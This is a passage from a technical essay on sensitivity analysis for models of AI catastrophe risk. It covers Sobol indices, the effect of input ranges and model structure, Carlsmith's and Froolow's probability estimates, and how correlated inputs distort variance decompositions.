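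*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model in Analytica, a visual modeling program. The model can replace each of his six probabilities with a distribution of possible values, which can represent disagreement among experts or how much one person's estimate might change with new evidence. As the distributions widen, the median risk falls from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, but the mean barely changes.

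The six premises above show why. If each has a probability of exactly 60 percent, the product is 0.6⁶ = 4.7 percent. If each is equally likely to be 30 or 90 percent, the median product is 2.0 percent, with three premises at each value. About two thirds of the combinations are at or below this median. The mean is still 4.7 percent because a few combinations give a much higher risk, up to 53 percent when all six premises are at 90 percent. Combinations with at least five premises at 90 percent are 11 percent of all combinations but account for more than half of the mean.

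The mean stays fixed because of a general rule:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + cov(X, Y)

For independent premises, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of the means. In the Analytica model, the mean falls slightly because it keeps each premise's median fixed instead of its mean.

*A Model-based Approach* overgeneralizes in stating that the median falls whatever the shape of the distributions. Suppose each premise has a probability of 66 percent in ten cases out of eleven and zero in the remaining case. The mean for each premise is still 60 percent, but the median product rises to 8.3 percent because more than half of the combinations contain no zero.

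#### Catastrophe or survival as the product

Carlsmith treats catastrophe as conjunctive, meaning several things must all happen to cause it. Other writers treat survival as conjunctive, for instance by arguing that catastrophe will follow unless people solve several problems in time. Widening the distributions then has the opposite effect. If survival required six successes with the same uncertain probabilities as above, the median risk of catastrophe would rise from 95.3 to 98.0 percent, while the mean would stay at 95.3 percent.

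This reversal requires a different model of how catastrophe happens. Rewording the premises would not cause it, because "The AI systems will be misaligned" and "The AI systems will not be misaligned" carry the same information as long as the distribution for one is the mirror image of the distribution for the other.

*A Model-based Approach* gives arguments for each model. Treating survival as a list of requirements may leave no room for muddling through, which is how humanity has handled earlier threats. But the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that survival needs many things to go right, because many groups are working on advanced AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. The article concludes that analysts should be uncertain about the model structure itself.

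#### Froolow's case for the low number

The pseudonymous writer Froolow draws a different conclusion from the same mathematics in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Froolow asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumes advanced AI gets built. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, picking one person's answer at random for each premise and multiplying the picked answers together. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6 percent, just over half were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were at 50 percent or more.

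Froolow argues that the simple average is misleading because the real world has either a low risk or a high one, and low-risk worlds are more common. The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilizations. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion other civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising.

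*A Model-based Approach* explains why the comparison fails. The chance that humanity is alone is the share of the distribution below one civilization, and extra uncertainty can increase that share a lot. The chance of catastrophe is the mean of the distribution of risks. Someone who believes a 30 percent risk and a 1 percent risk are equally likely should put the probability of catastrophe at 15.5 percent, even though the geometric mean is 5.5 percent. The 1.6 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, although Froolow presents it as one.

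The distribution is still informative because a government might prepare differently for a world with a 1 percent risk than for one with a 50 percent risk. Froolow's advice to find out which world we are in therefore does not depend on the 1.6 percent. Froolow compares the premises in simulations with risks below 3 percent and above 35 percent. One of the clearest differences is in the premise that AI systems' pursuit of power will grow until it disempowers humanity. When the probability of this premise is below about 50 percent, the overall risk is much more likely to be in the low group.

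The geometric mean is the average on a log scale, so to explain the spread around it, we rank the premises by the variance of their logs. This can reverse the ranking found on the probability scale. Suppose premise A is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, and premise B is 50 percent in nine cases out of ten and 0.1 percent in the other. On the probability scale, A's first-order index is 0.78 and B's is 0.13. On a log scale, A's index is 0.26 and B's is 0.74, because B's low value makes the risk 500 times smaller.

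Answers of exactly zero are a problem on the log scale because the log of zero is minus infinity. Froolow changed answers of 0 and 100 percent to 1 and 99 percent. Replacing 0 with 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent would barely change the mean, but it would make the affected products ten times smaller and so lower the geometric mean.

### The same results from different ranges

Input ranges can change the ranking even when the output stays the same. In the sixteen-run model, the hazard reaches the trigger in year 2 or 6, and the lag is one or three years. If the hazard instead reaches the trigger in year 2 or 4 (a trigger of 4 or 8 percent) and the lag is one or five years, the response still starts in year 3, 5, 7 or 9.

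All sixteen results are the same as before, with the same mean and variance. But the lag now moves the start by four years and the trigger by only two, so they swap indices:

| Input | Original ranges: first-order | Original ranges: total | New ranges: first-order | New ranges: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Lag | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

A ranking that puts the trigger above the lag therefore shows that, over the ranges chosen for each, uncertainty about the trigger causes more of the spread in the output than uncertainty about the lag. It can't show that triggers matter more than lags in general.

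In a linear model, doubling the width of an input's range quadruples the variance it contributes to the output. If two inputs each account for half of the output variance, doubling the range of one changes their shares to 80 and 20 percent. Ranges should also have the same meaning for every input. If an input follows a bell curve, its 90 percent interval is about 2.4 times as wide as its 50 percent interval, so treating a 90 percent interval as a 50 percent interval would inflate the input's variance almost sixfold.

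*Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (2022) shows that a one-to-one transformation of an input, such as changing its units or taking its log, leaves its importance unchanged as long as the transformed values keep the original probabilities. Assuming that all values of the trigger's log are equally likely, rather than all triggers between 4 and 12 percent, changes the probabilities by putting more weight on low triggers.

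### Testing the input distributions

Probabilities within a fixed range matter as well. If strong and weak responses are not equally likely, the analyst needs no new runs and can simply give the sixteen results different weights:

| Probability of a strong response | Output variance (squared points) | First-order index of strength | First-order index of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
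| 50% | 185 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 231 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Someone fairly confident that the response will be strong should mainly study the trigger, while someone fairly confident that it will be weak should study strength. Strength's index is higher in the 10 percent case than in the 50 percent case, even though strength itself is less uncertain, because the variance from the other inputs falls by a larger proportion. *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering* (2014) examines how indices change when an input's distribution becomes less dispersed.

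With many inputs, an analyst can't try every set of weights by hand. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, automate the search. Their method divides each input's range into intervals and calculates how much an index would change if each interval had slightly more probability. It then moves probability in the direction that changes the index most and recalculates all the indices by reweighting the existing runs. Heavy reweighting makes the estimates noisier, so the method accepts only changes that keep their standard deviation below a limit, which Hart and Gremaud suggest setting at 1.5 times the original.

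One study tested its method on a nine-input model of a spreading contaminant, with each input uniformly distributed within 30 percent of its best guess. The strength of the contaminant's source had the largest total sensitivity index, but it dropped to fifth under the least favorable distributions that the method accepted. Three other inputs had little influence under any of the distributions, so ignoring them was much safer than naming the most influential input.

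A companion paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), varies the joint distribution of the inputs, so they can also become dependent. It divides each total index by the sum of all total indices to separate changes in size from changes in relative importance. If neither changes much, the analyst can rely on the indices. If the sizes change but the relative values don't, only the relative importance is reliable. If two inputs swap ranks, their order is uncertain. An index that starts near zero but grows under some distributions is a reason to keep the input.

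Indices can also look robust because the test barely changed the input distributions. In one of the companion paper's tests, the procedure could make only tiny changes because it never divided the range of an input whose distribution was very uneven. Analysts also can't use reweighting to learn about anything outside the original ranges, because there are no runs there. Hart and Gremaud recommend starting with wide ranges that have more probability near the best guess. If the ends of a range are uncertain, the analyst can draw them at random too, which produces a mixture of many ranges.

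### Setting ranges from expert disagreement

Analysts have no measurements to set the range for most inputs to an AI catastrophe model, so they turn to experts. *A Model-based Approach* notes that one expert on AI risk may give 15 percent for a probability where another gives 80 percent, a gap that would be unusual among weather forecasters.

The Analytica model uses the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers. For each premise, it fits a bell curve to the log-odds of those estimates, centered on their median and with the same variance. This keeps every value between 0 and 100 percent and allows values between and beyond the reviewers' estimates. Froolow's simulations use only the answers people gave, which preserves the clusters and gaps in those answers.

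When expert estimates form clusters, a single range covering them all can misrepresent both the likely values and the variance. Suppose one expert thinks a societal response would cut the hazard by 20 to 40 percent, and another thinks it would cut it by 80 to 100 percent. A uniform range from 20 to 100 percent would put half of its probability between 40 and 80 percent, where neither expert puts any. Its variance would be 533 squared percentage points, compared with 933 for an equal mixture of the two experts' ranges. Of that 933, 900 comes from the difference between the experts and only 33 from the uncertainty within their individual ranges.

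Strength might therefore rank first over the pooled range and near the bottom over either expert's own range. The pooled ranking helps explain why the experts disagree, while the separate rankings show what each expert is unsure about. If the original runs cover the full range, the analyst can reweight them to get all three rankings with little extra work.

Picking each premise's answer from a different person also removes any correlation between a person's answers. Froolow acknowledges that the method fails when inputs are correlated. People who expect alignment to be hard may also expect containment to fail, and the covariance between those answers would then raise the average risk. When Froolow asked respondents for the overall risk directly, their answers averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 18.7 percent for the product of the average answers to each premise. The gap is consistent with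 such a correlation but could have other causes.

A gap between two groups' estimates is easier to divide among the premises on a log scale, where their contributions add up exactly. The average answers of the 14 self-described experts in Froolow's survey multiply to 29.6 percent, compared with 18.7 percent for all respondents. Froolow attributes almost all of this gap to the premise that AI will grow powerful enough to disempower humanity, which experts put at 75.9 percent and the whole group at 57.0 percent. But on a log scale, that premise accounts for 62 percent of the gap, and the premise that nobody will deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task accounts for another 23 percent.

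## Including the form of the response as an uncertain input

So far the form of the response has been an input like any other, with two values and its own index. This was easy because there were only two forms and both used the same trigger, lag and strength. Form is usually harder to rank than a number because it is a choice among equations. There is no obvious halfway point between an immediate response and a cap on monthly risk, for example, whereas an analyst can halve a lag. Forms also have no natural order, so a tornado diagram has no low and high end for them.

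Some parameters exist under only one form of the response. A gradual response has a build-up time and a cap has a ceiling, while an immediate response has neither. The analyst has to decide how to count the runs in which such a parameter has no effect.

### A switch that picks the form

The simplest solution is to add a switch to the inputs:

1. List the forms and give each a probability.
2. Add a column for the switch to the tables of input values. In each run, it picks one form at random with those probabilities.
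3. Draw a value for every parameter in every run, including parameters that only one form uses.
4. Run the equations of the chosen form and ignore any parameters that don't apply to it.

The formulas for estimating Sobol indices need no change, because they use only the model's outputs and never the input values.

*A global uncertainty and sensitivity procedure for the assessment of groundwater recharge* (Baroni, Oswald and Rivera Villarreyes, 2012) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Crosetto and Tarantola, in which a switch turned some uncertainties on in half of the runs and off in the other half. Later work replaced the switch with a number that picks an item from a list. For a field in northern Germany, Baroni and colleagues prepared 64 versions each of the weather data, the crop parameters and the soil properties, and calculated sensitivity indices for the three lists from 2,560 runs.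 Because the number is only a label, the items on a list can be whole sets of equations.

Baroni and Tarantola (2014), in *A General Probabilistic Framework for uncertainty and global sensitivity analysis*, used this method to rank a structural choice (how finely the model divides the soil into layers) alongside weather, crops, soil properties and measurement error. The main sources of uncertainty differed between evaporation, soil moisture and drainage. Baroni and Tarantola concluded that better measurements, soil parameters and weather data would improve the model.

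### Parameters that only one form has

Suppose that the gradual response in the sixteen-run model takes either one year or eight years to build up, with equal probability, instead of always four. The build-up time then has two sets of indices:

| Index of the build-up time | Gradual responses only | Both forms |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The indices are lower across both forms mainly because the build-up time has no effect in half of the runs. If the gradual form has probability q, the main effect of the build-up time is multiplied by q, so the variance of that effect is multiplied by q². The variance that counts toward the total index is multiplied only by q. A low first-order index can therefore mean that the parameter has little effect, or that it applies only in an unlikely form.

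The first column suits a reader who already expects a gradual response. For anyone else, a group index is helpful because it treats the form and its build-up time as one input. Here the first-order group index is 0.13, compared with 0.06 for the form alone and 0.03 for the build-up time alone. The interaction between them contributes 0.03. Dai, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *A new process sensitivity index to identify important system processes*, developed a similar index for groundwater models. It ranks whole processes, such as the conversion of rain to groundwater, when each process has several competing models with their own random parameters.

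In Morris screening, the same problem halves the μ* of the build-up time, because changing the build-up time has no effect under the immediate form. An analyst should look at the effects under each form separately before dropping such a parameter.

### Variance between forms and within them

The split of the variance behind the first-order index, known as the law of total variance, also works for forms. If F is the form,

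Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | F]) + E[Var(Y | F)]

The first term is the variance between forms, and the second is the average variance within them. In the original sixteen runs:

| Form | Average risk | Variance within the form (squared points) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 45.8% | 221 |
| Gradual | 53.1% | 123 |

The variance between forms is 13.3 squared points, or 7 percent of the total, which is the form's first-order index. The average variance within forms is 172.1, or 93 percent.

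The 93 percent includes the form's interactions with the other inputs. Those interactions account for about 4 percent of the total variance, so the form's total index is 0.11.

Analyzing each form separately shows what these interactions do to the ranking. These are the first-order indices:

| Input | Immediate only | Gradual only | Both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
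| Trigger | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Lag | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Strength and trigger nearly tie overall, but their ranking depends on the form of the response. Strength clearly matters more if the response is immediate, while the trigger matters more if it is gradual, because a gradual response that starts late never reaches full strength before the ten years end.

Separate analyses are easy to read when there are two forms, but someone with a dozen will want to combine them. Averaging the indices in the first two columns puts the trigger slightly ahead of strength, at 0.38 to 0.37. But each index is a share of its own form's variance, and the immediate form has almost twice as much variance as the other. Averaging the variances before dividing puts strength ahead, at 0.40 to 0.36.

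Dai and Ye (2015), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis for multiple scenarios and models*, average the variances across models and scenarios. A parameter missing from a model contributes zero there, so parameters that never appear in the same model can still be compared. They tested the method on an artificial aquifer, with four models and three rainfall scenarios. Precipitation's total sensitivity index for the water level ranged from 6 to 93 percent, depending on the model and scenario, and was 28 percent when all of them were combined as equally likely. The most important parameter, at 61 percent, was the permeability of the ground next to the river, although only two of the four models include it.

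The combined ranking depended heavily on the models' probabilities. In the wet scenario, precipitation's index ranged from 31 to 73 percent as Dai and Ye varied each model's probability between 5 and 85 percent. Their index covers only the variance within models. In the sixteen-run model, the index would leave out the 7 percent of variance that lies between forms, so an analyst should report that share next to it.

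### One flexible family instead of a list

An analyst can sometimes avoid a switch by finding one equation that includes several forms, much as one parameter in the AI Futures Model sets the shape of a growth curve. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, is a common choice. At time t, the response cuts the hazard by

a / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

where a is the strength, m is the date at which the response reaches half strength, and k is the steepness. Going from 10 to 90 percent of full strength takes 4.4/k years. With k = 1 this is 4.4 years, and with k = 44 it is about five weeks, which is practically a step. Form is now a number, and all the usual methods apply to it.

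The share of fast responses depends on whether the analyst samples steepness or build-up time uniformly. If every steepness from 1 to 44 is equally likely, 92 percent of responses build up in under a year, compared with 21 percent if every build-up time from 0.1 to 4.4 years is equally likely. The logistic curve also has no definite start. With k = 1, the response is already at 12 percent of its strength two years before m, so the analyst must cut off the early part to keep society in the model from responding before the trigger. In the sixteen-run model, using the build-up time as the parameter gives a simpler family of responses, because a build-up time of zero gives the immediate form.

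Another way to make form continuous is to blend the options. Mai, Craig and Tolson (2020), in *Simultaneously determining global sensitivities of model parameters and model structure*, did this with Raven, a river-modeling program that offers several equations for each process, such as snowmelt or evaporation. At each time step, Raven calculates the water flow from every chosen option and uses a weighted average. The analysis varies the weights at random along with the parameters.

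For a river in British Columbia, the options combined into 108 models with 35 parameters in total. Analyzing each model separately would have taken 3,258,000 runs, while the blended model needed 45,000 to rank the parameters. Thirteen parameters accounted for nearly all the variability due to parameters. When Mai and colleagues grouped the parameters by process, 42.1 percent of the variability came from processes that adjust the weather inputs, such as the energy available to melt snow, and 38.5 percent from processes at the surface.

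Blending also avoids conflicts between prepared lists when a parameter, such as soil thickness, affects several processes. If two lists each contain a value for it, a single run can receive two different values, and one has to overwrite the other. In a test with known answers, this made the list method considerably underestimate one process's index, while the blended method converged on the right values. In a catastrophe model, it is safest to keep any parameter that several forms share, such as the lag, in its own column instead of in the lists.

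A blending weight, however, sets each form's share of the response, not the probability that the form is correct. An equal blend of the two forms in the sixteen-run model is a new response that jumps to half strength at once and adds the rest over four years. If all blends are equally likely, most responses fall between the two forms, and the form's first-order index drops from 0.07 to about 0.03. Blending suits processes that can happen side by side, but makes less sense when only one option can be true, such as whether a treaty exists.

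An individual option's index measures variation within that option, while the weights that mix it with other options capture the effect of choosing it. One of Raven's snow options had an index of zero because it has no parameters to vary, yet the weights for the snow options had a large effect. Options can also vary by the same amount around very different averages, so similar indices for three infiltration options do not support Mai and colleagues' suggestion that the choice among them will not affect the model's performance.

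### Weights, lists and ranges

When a switch selects the form of the response, the form's index depends on the probability assigned to each form. If the gradual form has a probability of 10 percent instead of 50, the first-order index falls from 0.07 to 0.02. No choice of probabilities for these two forms raises it much above 0.07.

The length of the list matters too, especially when the analyst gives every item the same probability. If the list has two nearly identical versions of the gradual response, gradual responses get two thirds of the probability. The form's index stays at 0.07, but the trigger's index (0.36) is now higher than strength's (0.31). If the list instead has two versions of the immediate response, strength ranks first, with an index of 0.38 compared with 0.32 for the trigger. The analyst can prevent this by first dividing the probability among distinct families of forms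 and then dividing each family's share among its versions.

Parameter ranges can change the form's index even more. Here the two forms are equally likely, and only the build-up time of the gradual form changes:

| Build-up time | Average risk, gradual form | First-order index of form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47.8% | 0.005 |
| 4 years | 53.1% | 0.07 |
| 8 years | 57.9% | 0.22 |

An analyst could therefore report that the form of the response contributes negligible uncertainty or that it is one of the main sources, depending on what "gradual" means.

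### Matching the forms

A form's index can also include differences that have nothing to do with shape. Suppose the estimates for the gradual response come from a more pessimistic study, so that its strong setting cuts the hazard by 60 percent instead of 90. The form's first-order index rises from 0.07 to 0.17 because of this difference in strength, although neither curve has changed shape. Listing "no response" as a third form similarly raises the index to 0.31, but a response that never happens is better described as one with a strength of zero.

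To prevent this, the analyst can match the forms on some quantity. In the original sixteen runs, the forms have the same start date and eventual strength. This suits a question such as how much safer the world would be if governments could apply the same restrictions immediately. But the gradual response does less in total, because it spends up to four years at partial strength.

The analyst can instead match the two forms so that both remove the same cumulative hazard on average across the runs. This can be done by weakening the immediate response, from 90 to 56 percent and from 30 to 19 percent. The form's first-order index then falls to almost zero and its total index to 0.05. Strengthening the gradual response would not work, because a strong response starting in year 3 would have to cut the hazard by 111 percent to match the immediate one.

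Only an interaction with timing remains. The gradual form is now safer for responses that start in year 3 or 5, because it has time to reach its greater final strength, while the weaker immediate form is safer for those that start in year 7 or 9. Matching each pair of runs exactly, instead of on average, would remove even this difference, because the probability of catastrophe in this model depends only on the cumulative hazard.

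### Changing the structure of an AI risk model

Froolow, whose simulations of Carlsmith's premises appeared earlier, also argued in an essay that people who estimate AI risk refine their parameters much more than the structure of their models. A Carlsmith-type model leaves out the timing of its steps. Froolow turned it into a race in which the result depends on which of three events comes first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, or a solution to AI alignment so complete that the risk of losing control falls to zero.

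Each simulated race used dates drawn at random from the answers to a survey of people interested in AI risk, while the probabilities of the steps stayed fixed at the survey averages. Adding time in this way lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

The survey's median dates are between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for the solution to alignment, so a model that used only the medians would always have alignment solved slightly too late. But about 20 percent of the answers put alignment first, and random draws include such cases. Delaying the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in Froolow's model, an effect that a model without dates cannot show.

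Froolow lists several weaknesses. Alignment might come in stages, and money or expertise might limit it more than time does. Neither version of the model includes governments changing how much they fund alignment research in response to danger. Much of the probability removed from AI catastrophe also moved to other disasters, so humanity is not a third safer overall. The essay uses "s-risk" for a totalitarian state that permanently limits human flourishing. One reader objected that the term usually refers to suffering on a vast scale, but changing the label would not affect the calculation.

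The first of two more serious problems is double counting. If respondents had already allowed for alignment being solved in time when they answered the question about its difficulty, the race counts that possibility twice. Froolow tries to avoid this by using the original step only for the case in which alignment is trivially easy, but admits that some survey questions were ambiguous.

The estimate also had to fall, because with the step probabilities fixed, adding other outcomes that could happen first can only lower the chance that AI catastrophe happens first. A different structural change would raise the estimate. For example, if two independent AI projects each had a 9.8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 18.6 percent. The essay shows that structure can change the estimate substantially, but 6.7 percent is not necessarily a better estimate than 9.8 percent.

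A change of this size can still account for little of the variance. If both structures are equally likely, the variance between 9.8 and 6.7 percent is 2.4 squared percentage points. In Froolow's earlier simulations, which had a higher average risk, the 5 percent of runs at or above 50 percent contributed at least 49. Uncertainty about the premises would therefore dominate a variance ranking, even though the choice of structure changes the average by a third. Analysts who care about the average should report it separately for each structure.

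### Forms that nobody listed

Sensitivity indices do not measure the effect of a form left out of the analysis. A switch can select only the forms on its list, and a logistic curve that rises to a plateau cannot represent a response that later fades. Running the model more times does not help, because every run uses one of the forms already included.

In the sixteen-run model, neither form of the response ever ends. If an immediate response instead lapses after four years, perhaps because the public loses interest, the probability of catastrophe with the low trigger, short lag and strong setting rises from 16.6 to 47.3 percent. Starting that response two years later lowers the probability to 39.1 percent, because it then covers more of the dangerous later years.

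Adding this as a third form, with all three equally likely, leaves the form's first-order index at 0.07 but raises its total index from 0.11 to 0.23. Strength and the trigger were nearly tied before, but strength now has a first-order index of 0.37 and the trigger only 0.24, because an early start no longer reliably helps.

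## When parameters interact or are correlated

Judging inputs one at a time is misleading when they interact or are correlated. Inputs interact when the model's equations make the effect of one depend on the value of another, whereas correlation reflects what the analyst believes about the inputs, for example that a society quick to notice danger will probably also respond forcefully. Either can occur without the other. The sixteen-run model has interactions even though its inputs are independent, and a model that simply adds two correlated numbers has no interaction.

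An analyst can find interactions between parameters by running the model, but must rely on evidence or judgment about the world to determine how the inputs are correlated.

### Where the 18 percent comes from

Interactions cause 18 percent of the variance in the sixteen-run model. An input's total index shows how much it interacts, but not with which other inputs. A second-order index fills this gap. It is the share of variance due to the interaction between two particular inputs, after removing their main effects. Francom and Nachtsheim note that most research has estimated only main and total effects because of the computing cost, but sixteen results are few enough to calculate everything:

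| Interaction | Share of output variance |
|---|---|
| Trigger and strength | 12.2% |
| Strength and form | 2.6% |
| Strength and lag | 2.5% |
| All others | 0.9% |

The largest share comes from four averages, each over the two lags and the two forms:

| | 4% trigger | 12% trigger | Effect of the higher trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response | 28.8% | 54.1% | +25.3 points |
| Weak response | 54.3% | 60.5% | +6.3 points |

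Without an interaction, the two effects in the last column would be equal, but they differ by 19.0 points. For inputs with two equally likely values, the interaction effect is a quarter of that difference, or 4.75 points, the same as before. Its square, 22.5, is 12.2 percent of the total variance of 185.4.

Three of the four averages are between 54 and 61 percent, and only a response that is both early and strong brings the risk well below that. The strength of a response hardly matters if it starts too late, because little hazard is left to cut, and its timing hardly matters if it is weak, because it cuts little whenever it starts. This interaction causes 15 percent of the variance among the four averages, compared with a third if the three higher averages were exactly equal.

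Strength is involved in nearly all of the interactions because the cumulative hazard that a response removes is its strength multiplied by a number that depends only on its start year and form. The curve that converts cumulative hazard to probability adds only a little more interaction, since interactions already cause 14 percent of the variance in cumulative hazard.

### How interactions mislead

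The growth rate in the earlier population model showed that a small first-order index is a poor reason to drop an input. An input can matter even if its first-order index is zero. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, study the model Y = X₁ + X₂ × X₃. If the inputs are independent, with means of 0 and variances of 1, X₂ has a first-order index of zero, because the average of Y over the other inputs is zero whatever value X₂ takes. But its total index is 0.5, and fixing it at zero would remove half of the variance of Y.

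Something similar happens in the sixteen-run model if the response lapses. Suppose the response is strong and immediate but ends after four years, and only the trigger and the lag are uncertain:

| | 1-year lag | 3-year lag | Effect of the longer lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% trigger | 47.3% | 39.1% | −8.2 points |
| 12% trigger | 41.8% | 56.4% | +14.6 points |

A longer lag helps with the low trigger, because the four years of restraint then cover a more dangerous period, but it wastes time with the high trigger. On average the longer lag adds only 3.2 points, so its first-order index is 0.06, while its total index is 0.80. An analyst who saw only the average would conclude that the lag barely matters. If the analyst then fixed it at one year, a later trigger would appear to make the world 5.5 points safer, although with a three-year lag it makes the world 17.2 points more dangerous.

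Another mistake is to add up total indices as if they were shares of the variance. In the original sixteen runs, strength has a total index of 0.52 and the trigger 0.46. Reporting that these two inputs cause 98 percent of the variance would count their shared interaction twice. Learning both would remove 80 percent of the variance on average, and learning only the other two inputs would leave 86 percent. An analyst could fairly report either figure if they explained it.

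Fixing one input can also change the ranking of the others, as the two tornado diagrams showed for a single base case. It can happen in a global analysis too. These are the first-order indices when the trigger varies and when the analyst fixes it:

| Input | Trigger varies | Trigger fixed at 4% | Trigger fixed at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Form | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
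| Lag | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Output variance (squared points) | 185 | 206 | 41 |

With the trigger fixed at 12 percent, the lag moves from last place to a narrow first. Its main effect is slightly smaller than before, but the variance from strength has fallen sharply, so the lag has a larger share of a much smaller total. The early trigger had been masking the lag's importance. Strength still leads the lag on the total index, by 0.43 to 0.42, so the three inputs are effectively tied. Modelers often fix an input because they feel sure of its value, or because a previous study used the same one, without checking how that changes the ranking.

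### Trigger and lag as one input

In the sixteen-run model, the trigger and the lag affect the result only by setting the year in which the response starts, which is the year the hazard reaches the trigger plus the lag. Ranking the two separately is therefore somewhat artificial.

A group index can treat several inputs as one. The index for the form and its build-up time, for example, treats them as a single input, timing. Hart and Gremaud explain that when inputs are independent, the gap between a group's first-order and total indices measures how much the group interacts with the other inputs.

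The average risk is 37.7 percent for responses that start in year 3, 45.4 percent for year 5, 53.9 percent for year 7 and 60.7 percent for year 9. The variance of these four averages is 75.0, and dividing it by the total variance of 185.4 gives a first-order index of 0.40.

| Input or group | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Timing (trigger and lag) | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Strength | 0.34 | 0.52 |
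| Form | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Strength ranked first when the trigger and the lag were treated separately, but timing, which combines them, now ranks first on both indices. The separate ranking understated the importance of timing because the modeler had split it into two parameters. Splitting it further, for example by dividing the lag into the time to notice, the time to agree and the time to act, would make each part look even less important without changing the model's results.

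The group index also avoids the earlier problem with input ranges, where changing the ranges swapped the indices of the trigger and the lag even though all sixteen results stayed the same. The indices for timing are 0.40 and 0.56 with either set of ranges.

The choice of groups can determine which one ranks highest. Form could reasonably join timing, since a gradual build-up works much like a delay. The first-order index for timing would then be 0.48, further ahead of strength. But form could also join strength, as part of what the response does once it begins. The index for strength would then be 0.44, above timing's 0.40. It is best to choose groups before seeing the results, and a group is easiest to defend when its members affect the output through a single quantity, as the trigger and the lag do.

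Estimating a group's indices from samples is no harder than estimating a single input's. The analyst copies all the group's columns from table B into table A at once, so each group needs only one mixed table.

### What correlation does to the indices

So far the inputs have been independent. Suppose instead that more cautious societies tend to respond both earlier and more strongly. In the sixteen-run model, let 80 percent of societies with the 4 percent trigger respond strongly, and 80 percent of those with the 12 percent trigger respond weakly. Strong and weak responses are still equally common overall, as are the two triggers, but the earlier trigger and the strong response now have a correlation of 0.6. The lag and the form remain independent.

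The sixteen results don't change, only their probabilities. The average risk falls from 49.4 to 46.6 percent, because the safest combination becomes more common, and the standard deviation rises from 13.6 to 16.0 points. The indices change much more:

| Input | Independent: first-order | Independent: total | Correlated: first-order | Correlated: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
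| Trigger | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Form | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Lag | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 0.82 | 1.19 | 1.36 | 0.62 |

With independent inputs, the first-order indices add up to at most 1 and the total indices to at least 1. Neither limit holds here. Strength's total index is also well below its first-order index, which would be a sign of a bad estimate if the inputs were independent.

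This happens because learning one input now reveals something about the other. A strong response suggests an early trigger, so each input's main effect includes part of the other's. The first-order indices count this shared part twice. The total indices leave most of it out, because knowing the trigger already gives a good idea of the strength.

The analyst can no longer treat the indices as shares of a single total, but each index still has its own meaning. Learning the strength would remove 63 percent of the variance on average, and then learning the trigger would remove another 21 percent. Hart and Gremaud point out that an input's total index can still be interpreted as the error of the best approximation that leaves that input out. The best possible formula using only the trigger, lag and form would therefore miss 24 percent of the variance.

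#### Why the standard decomposition fails

Owen and Prieur's *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) explains the failure with a linear model. The simplest version is Y = X₁ + X₂, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. When X₁ has the value x₁, the average of X₂ is ρx₁, so the average of Y is (1 + ρ)x₁. For the same reason, the main effect of X₂ is (1 + ρ)x₂. The two main effects add up to (1 + ρ)(x₁ + x₂), so a leftover term of −ρ(x₁ + x₂) is needed to recover Y.

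The standard decomposition attributes any variance that the main effects leave unexplained to interactions. This model only adds its inputs, so it has no interactions, but the correlation between the inputs produces a term that looks like one. The terms of the decomposition also covary, so their separate variances don't add up to the variance of Y. With a correlation of 0.5, each input has a first-order index of 0.75 and a total index of 0.25.

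Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, separate the effects of interaction and correlation. Their method requires that no input be an exact function of the others and that the dependence not be too extreme. It splits each term's contribution to the output variance into a structural part, the term's own variance, and a correlative part, its covariance with other terms. If the output is the sum of two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, each input has a structural part of 1 and a correlative part of ρ, and the interaction is correctly zero. A correlative part can be negative, so the parts can't always be read as shares of the variance.

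Correlation also breaks the usual sampling procedure. Replacing one column of table A with a column from table B pairs each trigger with the strength from an unrelated row. In the example, half of the early triggers in the mixed table would have a weak response, when only a fifth should. Some combinations may be impossible, such as a world that has no treaty but has a value for the treaty's strength. The analyst instead has to draw the new strength from its distribution given the trigger.

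### An input that the model never uses

In the extreme case, an input does not appear in the model's equations. Let Y = X₁, where X₁ is the strength of society's response, and let the absent input X₂ be how worried people say they are about AI in opinion polls. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ.

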